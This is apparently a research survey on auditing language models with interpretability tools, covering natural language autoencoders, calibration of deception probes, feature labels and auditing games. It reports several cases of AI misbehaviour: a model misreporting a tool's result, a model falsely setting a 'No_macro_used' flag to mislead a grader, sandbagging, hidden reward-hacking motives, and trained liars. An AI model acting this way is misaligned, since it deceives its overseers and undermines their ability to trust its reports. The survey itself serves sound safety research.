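Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same argument in general terms. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Reconstruction tests only whether the information is sufficient.

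*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft paper, used a natural language autoencoder's reconstructor to score how well different descriptions fit an activation. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a fluent description with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time. That result comes from 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, and is compatible with the 50% expected by chance.

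To test whether the reconstructor was relying on a private code in the NLA's wording rather than on its meaning, Denamganaï had another model paraphrase the descriptions. This made little difference, so a private code is an unlikely explanation.

An important weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï treated the NLA's descriptions as correct, although such descriptions often contain false claims. Many comparisons may therefore have been between a partly false description and a slightly more false one. The false claims were also about the conversation, so an auditor could have caught them by reading it. The experiment didn't test claims about what the model was thinking, which an auditor can't check that way.

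### Evidence that the descriptions reflect the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs in several ways that don't depend on reconstruction quality. The NLAs' claims generally agreed with the active sparse autoencoder features, though they were often more specific. The researchers also tested the NLAs on tasks with known answers, and their scores improved over the course of training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The researchers expect that an ordinary model with access to the full text would do well on all of these tasks.

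Their strongest evidence comes from editing the descriptions. In the passage about the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added a scaled version of the difference to the model's own activation:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

About half the time, the edit made the model end its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This could just be because adding the idea of a mouse makes the word "mouse" more likely.

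In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention a preferred answer, so they conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward.

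Šekrst and Geld think the experiment shows only that the altered state affects the model's choice, and that this state could represent the instructions rather than a belief. The difference carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had told it that even numbers bring a penalty. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

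Both editing experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn edited text into a change that affects the model as expected, but not that every claim in the original description was true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens and recorded whether any of the descriptions mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had such a description. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned the suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the NLA flagged only two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

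The share of flagged transcripts rose when the researchers altered the model's activations to increase its suspicion, and fell when they altered them to reduce that suspicion. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. But the share isn't a calibrated probability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

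Šekrst and Geld again offer a different explanation, which is that test prompts often have an artificial style or a recognisable format that a model could represent without concluding that it is being tested. An auditor can reasonably say that something inside the model differs between tests and ordinary use. Calling that difference a belief relies on the NLA's wording, which these experiments didn't verify.

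## How far probe scores and feature activations can be read as confidence

If a deception probe returns 0.95 for a model's answer, an auditor can read that as a 95% chance of deception only if the probe is calibrated on similar answers. The same score can correspond to a different probability when the subject, the writing style or the rate of deception changes. An auditor may therefore misread a probe score even though, unlike a decoder's sentences, it can't contain an invented name or quotation.

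### Good rankings, poor probabilities

A probe can rank cases well and still give misleading probabilities. In the earlier worked example, the probe's total was 2, which the sigmoid turned into a score of 0.88. Doubling all the probe's weights and its constant would raise the total to 4 and the score to 0.98. Every other case's total would double too, so the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the scores would imply much more confidence.

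Training can cause this kind of inflation. Once a probe separates its training examples perfectly, larger weights fit them even better, because they push the scores towards 0 and 1. Perfect separation is easy when a probe has more weights than examples. Researchers often penalise large weights during training, which limits the inflation but doesn't guarantee calibration.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured the calibration of probes on medical exam questions. They gave four small language models questions paired with a right or wrong answer, and trained probes on the models' activations to tell whether the answer was right. On new questions in the same textbook style, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) across the four models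 and four writing styles was 0.341. This is well above the 0.06 to 0.18 for the activation oracles' agreement rates, although the tasks were very different.

Platt scaling, which uses examples with known answers to fit a curve from raw scores to probabilities, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.135. However, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still did not meet the usual standard for good calibration, an ECE below 0.05.

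Some probes are much better calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.010 or less for probes that detect machine-written text, though only in a small analysis. Because calibration varies between probes, an auditor has to measure it for each one.

### When the data change

Mishra and colleagues also tested questions that differed from the training data, by rewriting the textbook questions as a patient, a doctor taking notes and a casual internet user might phrase them. The AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average. For one model, the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles, so a score of 0.5 could be high in one style and low in another.

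The same probes' AUROC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, on questions from an Indian medical entrance exam, which is barely better than chance. On a third set of exam questions, it fell by 0.12. Neither the topics nor the question format explained the larger drop, and the researchers suspect the way the exam's wrong answers were written. Yet on the two larger models, the probes still worked moderately well on forum posts by real patients, which looked less like the training data than either exam did. So an auditor can't reliably predict whether a probe will still work from how closely new data resembles the training data.

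Deception probes can fail even more sharply. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained probes to tell the two apart. He then told the models to answer in styles such as a pirate's or a robot's.

| Test of a probe on the largest model | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same kind of data as in training | 1.00 |
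| Eight unfamiliar styles | 0.49 |
| Four unfamiliar styles, using activations from another layer | 0.92 |
| The same four styles and layer, after training on four other styles | 0.98 |

Using a different layer or more varied training data largely prevented the collapse to chance, but an auditor who saw only the perfect result on the original data would have had no reason to expect it. The probe also failed on a different kind of deception. When Kumar applied it to answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, the AUROC was 0.15, so honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

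The researcher's label for what the probe detects, "deception", may be wrong. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored its instructions and answered correctly. The probe identified these just as well as the actual falsehoods, so it probably detected the instruction to lie, or an intention to follow it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar control test, in which probes could tell honest and deceptive instructions apart even when the response made no claim that could be a lie.

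Auditors are most interested in models that learned during training to hide something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 such models for *Did you lie?* and checked their hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning. They scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers, for which guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that lied because a prompt told them to, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained liars.

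A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that giving probes activations from more layers didn't always help them detect kinds of lies missing from their training data.

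Probes can also generalise well to new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial examples to recognise requests in which an AI's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91 on six other datasets, most of which contained real conversations.

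Even these scores weren't reliable probabilities. The researchers wanted to send the least certain cases to a language model for a second opinion. Because the probe was poorly calibrated, they couldn't assume that these cases had scores near 0.5, so they sent cases near the median score instead. Individual words could also cause the probe to misclassify text. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency".

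### Thresholds and false alarms

Auditors can avoid reading scores as probabilities by choosing a threshold and measuring how often harmless cases exceed it. This false-alarm rate is easier to interpret than a raw score, but it can also change with the data.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. The probes had to predict whether the agent would follow instructions planted in some tool results. Gao used 100 cases to set a threshold intended to keep the false alarm rate below 10%. On 75 new cases, the false alarm rate was 18.7%. If the two sets of cases were alike, a difference that large would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

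Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for ranking individual attempts, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. AUROC summarises performance over every threshold, including many that would cause too many false alarms to be usable.

Small samples make strict thresholds hard to set. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless examples. If at least 5% of all harmless cases actually score above it, the chance that none of the $m$ examples did is at most

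$$0.95^m$$

That chance drops below 5% only when $m$ reaches 59, so the auditor needs at least 59 independent examples to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 were available, so he set no threshold.

Repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate further. If each check of a harmless case has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). An auditor who scores every token of a transcript and reports the highest score has the same problem, although the scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent.

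Mistakes in setting thresholds can also exaggerate a probe's performance. An earlier deception probe had a reported detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the published code that set the threshold, and the detection rate was 73.2% after they corrected it.

### When bad cases are rare

Even a probe with known and stable error rates can produce mostly false flags. In an invented example, a probe catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An auditor runs it on 100,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. On average, the probe would flag 95 bad transcripts and 999 harmless ones.

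| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, or about 9%. If the threshold was 0.95, every one of those flags has a score above 0.95. In general, if $p$ is the share of bad cases, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

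$$\frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1 - p)}$$

The same problem affects individual scores. Researchers often test probes on data with equal numbers of good and bad cases, as McKenzie and colleagues did. If a probe is perfectly calibrated on such data, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the case is bad. But if only 1 case in 1,000 is bad, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 19 to 999, a probability of about 2%. The figure for the flags in the table is higher, at 9%, because many of them would have scores well above 0.95. A 95% probability in this setting would require a score of about 0.99995.

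The flags are still useful because they cut the auditor's reading from 100,000 transcripts to 1,094, and a flagged transcript is about 87 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. A second check could remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the probe and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 90% of the transcripts flagged by both would be bad.

Two probes trained on the same examples are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A probe and a language model may be a better pair, since McKenzie and colleagues found signs that they make different errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that a combination of the two missed fewer bad cases than the language model alone, even though the language model in the combination checked less than 10% of cases.

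Real detection rates are often lower than in this example. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes requests while wrongly flagging 1% of other requests. If 1 request in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's flags would be correct.

### What a feature activation measures

A probe score at least lies between 0 and 1, but a feature's activation strength has no upper limit, and its scale is set by convention. Doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its strength would leave the rebuilt activation the same, so researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. A strength of 30 therefore doesn't mean 30%, and it may be ordinary for one feature and exceptional for another.

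Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used features as monitors in GPT-2 small, an old, very simple language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". Munigety found features that responded to a particular name, typically 30 to 50 units more strongly when that name was the right answer. Given how he weighted missed errors against false alarms, the best alarm threshold was 15, a number that applies only to those features and that task.

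An auditor could turn a feature's activation strength into a probability by collecting labelled examples and measuring what fraction have the property at each strength. The feature would then work as a probe, and its probabilities would depend on the labelled examples, as any probe's do.

A feature may also activate strongly but have little influence on what the model does. When Munigety removed 15 of the name features at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of sentences. The more selectively a feature responded to one name, the less effect removing it tended to have (a correlation of −0.56). These results come from a few features in one small model, but they show why a high feature activation isn't evidence that the model is using the concept in the label.

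### Whether the label is right

The meaning of a feature activation depends on its label, so an auditor who reads "blue, 31.4" is trusting both the number and a generated label that may be wrong.

Researchers encountered this problem before sparse autoencoders became common, when they were describing neurons, the individual units of a network. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) called it an "interpretability illusion". Judging by the sentences that activated it most, a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could appear to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. A label based on the strongest examples can therefore fit those examples well and still be wrong elsewhere.

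Huang and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that matched its description and no others, and whether changing the neuron affected the model's use of the described concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no effect on the model's use of the concepts. These results may not apply to labels for sparse autoencoder features, because researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to find units that are easier to describe.

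A label can also describe a feature that arose partly by chance during training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

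They traced this to a few extremely large activation values, which put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder can build that direction from many different combinations of features, and each run found a different one. The same direction inflated the usual measure of reconstruction quality. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the information about the text is likely to be.

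Delisle and Tan largely solved the problem by removing the dominant direction before training, after which 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred. Some models hardly had the problem, such as Gemma 2 9B, the model from the secret-word game, where 92% of the top features recurred without correction. The researchers didn't test labels, but an auditor can check an important feature by training a second dictionary and seeing whether a similar one appears.

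### How much confidence each number deserves

Probes, features and decoders fail in different ways, which affects how auditors can catch their mistakes. A probe for "blue" cannot show that the real secret is "moon", and it may return a high score for a related property. But an auditor can run it on thousands of labelled examples and measure how often it is wrong.

A wrong feature label causes the same mistake every time the feature appears, so correcting the label once helps with every later reading. A decoder can add content that the activation lacks, and this content may be different in each passage, so the auditor has to check each claim separately.

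An auditor should read a probe score as a probability only if the probe was calibrated on labelled cases like the current ones, with a similar share of bad cases. If only the share of bad cases differs, the auditor can correct the score as in the example above. If the style or the kind of deception has changed, even the ranking of cases may be wrong, and the score is at most a reason to look more closely.

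A feature activation is evidence that the current text resembles others on which the feature was active, but it can't be read as a probability. An auditor can read some of those other texts to judge whether the feature's label fits. Neither a probe score nor a feature activation is necessarily more reliable than a decoder's agreement rate that has been tested on known answers.

Collecting suitable test cases for ordinary properties may not take long. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 labelled examples from a new setting significantly improved their probes. But auditors have no confirmed real examples of a hidden goal that a model acquired in training, so they must rely on models that researchers deliberately trained to hide something.

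## What audits and human tests of interpretability tools show

A narrow search of research papers from mid-2025 onwards, which could have missed relevant work, found no experiment that presented the same finding to human auditors as a probe score, as a list of labelled features and as a decoder's sentence. In the closest human tests, people used feature labels, but the researchers did not measure how much people believed the labels.

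### Can people use the descriptions?

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, had three people judge 50 features each. For each feature, they read a description and two texts on similar subjects, one that activated the feature strongly and one that didn't activate it at all. They then had to pick the text that activated it. Someone guessing would get about 25 right.

| Source of the description | Average correct, out of 50 |
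|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, a public library of feature labels | 31.00 |
| Activation oracle | 31.67 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |

SAEExplainer is a language model trained to label features. During training, it generates several labels for a feature, and another model writes short texts to fit each label. The training rewards labels whose texts activate the feature and penalises plausible labels whose texts don't.

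The scores understate how much the descriptions differed, because guessing raises low scores more than high ones. If people either knew the answer from the description or guessed at random, 31.67 correct answers would mean that they knew about 13 of the 50, and 43.67 that they knew about 37. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three annotators, but the gap between Claude and SAEExplainer could well be. The oracle was also given a kind of input it wasn't trained on, the direction of a single feature rather than activations from real text.

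This test measured how useful the descriptions were. It can't reveal over-trust, because every description was in words, nobody stated their confidence, and people had to choose a text even if they thought the description was nonsense.

He and colleagues give an example of a label that could easily fool a reader. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, responded to film titles containing the word "Hates". GPT-5 labeled it as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The label is clear and specific, but a text written to fit it did not activate the feature.

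An imprecise label can also be good enough for choosing between two texts. When a language model wrote new sentences to fit SAEExplainer's labels, only 27% to 58% of those sentences, depending on the model and layer, reached half of the labeled feature's highest recorded activation.

*C$^{2}$R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, compared people with a language model at predicting whether texts would activate a feature. Three annotators each made 450 predictions, covering 30 features in all. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, and the scores derived from the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.74. Language models may therefore apply feature labels much as people do, though applying a label is a narrower skill than knowing when to doubt it.

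### Games with human auditors

In an auditing game, researchers hide a fault in a model and a team that doesn't know what the fault is tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such games. In one, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In the other, some models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests, and ordinary access to the models' outputs was not enough to identify them. Neither result isolates the effect of reading evidence as prose rather than numbers.

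In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the researchers examined feature lists from two of the sandbagging models after the second game. Labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal appeared more often than in the original model, but the researchers disagreed about whether the lists would have helped the team. The strength of one feature correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. The researchers also already knew which models were sandbagging, which makes a label like "hedging" look more suspicious.

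Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again. Most of what we know about how people read decoder text in real work therefore comes from developers' accounts of their own audits.

### The misreported tool call

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had already shown that the model sometimes ignored the output of a tool it had called. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

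The NLA passages suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, then gone back to that stored answer instead of using the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect.

An auditor who read only one of those passages might have reported that the model was planning to deceive the user. The researchers noticed that the references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. They concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy rather than planning a lie.

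To check whether the model had stored an answer, they drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, before the tool had run. It contributed more to the output than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result.

The graph supported the hypothesis with a slight correction, since the model used both answers but gave more weight to its own. The graph didn't test the claim about deception, which still depends on the NLA's wording and on where the words appeared.

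### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the NLA passages repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. These references began before the prompt mentioned vodka, a possible cue, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

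They then counted the languages named in the NLA passages for five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The passages named the right language well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. The languages named were therefore not just random, which was a reasonable worry because such passages often contain false details.

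The researchers suspected that the language switching came from faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They later found such examples in the training data. This is good evidence for their suspicion, because the data existed independently of the NLA and the search might have found none. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the switching.

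The discovery may not have required prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that they could hardly have known what to look for with a tool that requires the user to specify it. But a reply in Russian is a strong hint, and an auditor could have run a probe for Russian over the prompt or looked for a Russian feature. Either method might have picked up the early signal, but neither would have given the auditor the idea that the model was guessing the user's native language, and that idea pointed to the training data.

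### Cases with weaker support

In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48 even though its own calculations came to 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers when they turned to the NLA, which helped them trace the behaviour to its training data. Someone who reads several paragraphs with a theory in mind can often find a phrase that fits, so an NLA explanation that fits the theory is weaker evidence when the theory came first. The training data are again better evidence than the NLA's explanation.

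A finding about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to confirm. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its code that set "No_macro_used" to true. NLA passages described the line as a way to mislead a grader, a motive that never appeared in the model's output. The line is clearly false, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA. To study this kind of reasoning further, the researchers used the odd-number prompt on Opus 4.6, and Šekrst and Geld dispute what that experiment shows.

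NLAs also missed some of a model's suspicion that it was being tested. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, its written output revealed this suspicion more often than the NLA passages did. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even the passages for tokens right beside the stated suspicion didn't mention it. Running an NLA on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which tokens to examine and may miss the relevant ones.

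Caveats can disappear when researchers turn such passages into a statistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for a wider audience, reports that NLAs indicated the model was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The figure depends on the researchers' rule of checking 50 passages per transcript, which their paper calls arbitrary. As with repeated probe checks, checking more passages makes a flag more likely. If each passage had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, checking 50 passages would flag 26% of transcripts, and checking 100 would flag 45%. The comparison with ordinary conversations is still informative, because the same rule flagged fewer than 1% of them.

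### An automated auditor with an NLA

Language models can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used repeated runs to compare interpretability tools on a game with a known answer.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why. The automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting errors in the scoring.

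Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the automated auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive behind them. The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect the habits to that motive, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

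This is the best evidence that prose can reveal something a feature list misses, but the researchers' prior knowledge helped. They trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had located the idea of reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown motive wouldn't know which layer to pick.

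The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so it already contained facts about the invented study. Li and colleagues found that decoders can repeat facts from their own training even when the inspected model doesn't contain them. Here the target did contain the facts, so the NLA's answer was correct, but at least part of it may have come from the NLA's own training rather than the target's activations.

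The researchers had changed the audit's grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules favoured evidence from training data. That was reasonable, but it allowed the automated auditor to win by repeating a true sentence from the NLA without questioning it. The win rate doesn't measure how often the auditor would have repeated a false one, and it counts a confident wrong answer the same as an inconclusive report.

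The NLA did not help when the automated auditor could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents. Searching alone worked well, and the researchers describe the NLA as almost a distraction.

### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues tested more tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

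The automated auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, writing the user's messages, or fixing the start of a reply | 34.5–35.0% |
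| The same three techniques, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in simulated conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Activation oracles were among the best activation-based tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. The five activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

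Results for one of the 56 models come close to the missing comparison. This model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The automated auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with labelled features and 14 of 16 with an oracle's descriptions. If labelled features and the oracle's descriptions were equally good, a difference this large between them would occur about 5% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this model as an example of tools making a difference, so it may not be typical. Two of the methods that used no activations succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

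A tool could do well when a language model only read its output and guessed the behaviour, yet add little to a full investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and traced it partly to how the automated auditor used its evidence. The auditor never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

The automated auditor also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder returned a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and usually missed the cheating.

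Clear prose didn't prevent such mistakes. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries, which are written by a language model, described this growing enthusiasm directly, but the automated auditor misread it as flattery.

The summaries also narrowed the automated auditor's search. With them, it found a tendency to give in to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Runs that used the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as runs with chat alone, and half of those runs used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. The summaries covered a limited set of situations, and the auditor stopped exploring others. This looks like over-reliance on written reports, though the reports themselves may have been accurate.

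### From automated auditors to people

These success rates depend heavily on how researchers built the models. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained 163 medical models to treat patients differently according to gender, age or race, and had an automated auditor look for the bias. All three of their interpretability tools helped on the models with a racial bias, but altering activations to promote honesty lowered the average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale on those with an age bias.

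How much the tools revealed also varied with how well each model had kept its original abilities. One tool revealed more about racial bias in models that were better at medicine, but less about gender bias in models that were better at conversation. A tool's performance on planted faults may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on faults that arise in ordinary training, whoever does the auditing.

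It is also uncertain whether results from language models apply to people. An automated auditor can read thousands of feature labels without getting tired, so a long, noisy list may hinder it less than it would a person. Sheshadri and colleagues still had to filter the lists and the oracle's answers heavily because the raw output was too long and noisy for the automated auditor. People may rely more on a readable summary than an automated auditor does, and benefit more from it.

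People can also learn that a tool is unreliable and remember it in the next audit, whereas these automated auditors started afresh each time. A decoder's style may also seem unusually natural to an automated auditor. In Anthropic's game, one Claude model read text from another, which had learned its style from summaries by a third. It is unknown whether that makes the auditor more trusting than a person.

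Nor did these experiments report the automated auditors' confidence in each claim they read, or how many false claims they accepted.

### Finding leads and believing them

This evidence can be read as showing that prose helps auditors find things that numeric scores don't reveal. The automated auditor's results with an NLA and the idea about the user's native language both support this reading. In both cases, an explanation tied several observations together, which a probe can't do and a feature list leaves to the reader.

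Alternatively, decoders may look better than they are because researchers mostly publish the leads that worked. Suppose one auditor gets 20 hypotheses from a decoder and confirms four, while another gets five from a better decoder and also confirms four. If each publishes only the four successes, the two tools look equally good, although one was right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge false details and missed signals, but case studies can't show how often hypotheses fail.

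Both readings can be right. If each hypothesis takes a day to check, even the worse decoder yields one confirmed finding for every five days of work, which may be worth the time before a major model release. The same decoder would be dangerous if auditors reported its hypotheses without checking them.

Anthropic's researchers checked NLA text and advise others to treat it as a source of hypotheses. Their checks worked best on claims about things they could inspect separately, such as a stored answer or a batch of training data. Claims about motives, such as an intent to deceive a user or mislead a grader, were much harder to verify, and they matter more when deciding whether to release a model.

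## Experiments on showing uncertainty to the reader

Anthropic's researchers treated NLA text as a source of hypotheses, but a confidently worded sentence doesn't prompt other readers to do the same. Software could prompt them by showing how uncertain the tool's output is. Researchers have tried showing uncertainty with words, numbers and coloured marks, but their participants, mostly online workers, read ordinary AI answers rather than decoder text.

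Any warning can lower over-reliance by making people doubt everything. Researchers can check for this by measuring the acceptance gap, which is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. A useful display widens this gap. For example, someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. If a warning lowers both rates by 10 points, the gap is still 30, and the person is no better at finding errors.

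### Hedges in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. Half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and with an impersonal hedge for another, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

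| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and made people more accurate. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had smaller effects that were not significant. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so this is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better.

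Because the AI was right half the time, the agreement rate $a$ and the accuracy $c$ together imply both kinds of error:

$$\text{over-reliance} = a - c + 0.5, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = 1.5 - a - c$$

With first-person hedges, people accepted about 52% of the wrong answers, down from about 67% without hedges, and rejected about 2% of the right ones, down from about 5%. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers therefore grew from about 28 to 46 percentage points. These figures are rough because the published percentages are estimates from statistical models rather than plain averages. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the improvement to lower over-reliance.

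Random hedges probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones because people could turn to a more accurate source than the AI. Those without the AI were right 74% of the time, mostly by searching the web, while the AI was right only 50% of the time. In the first-person group, people reported using their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both, so the hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

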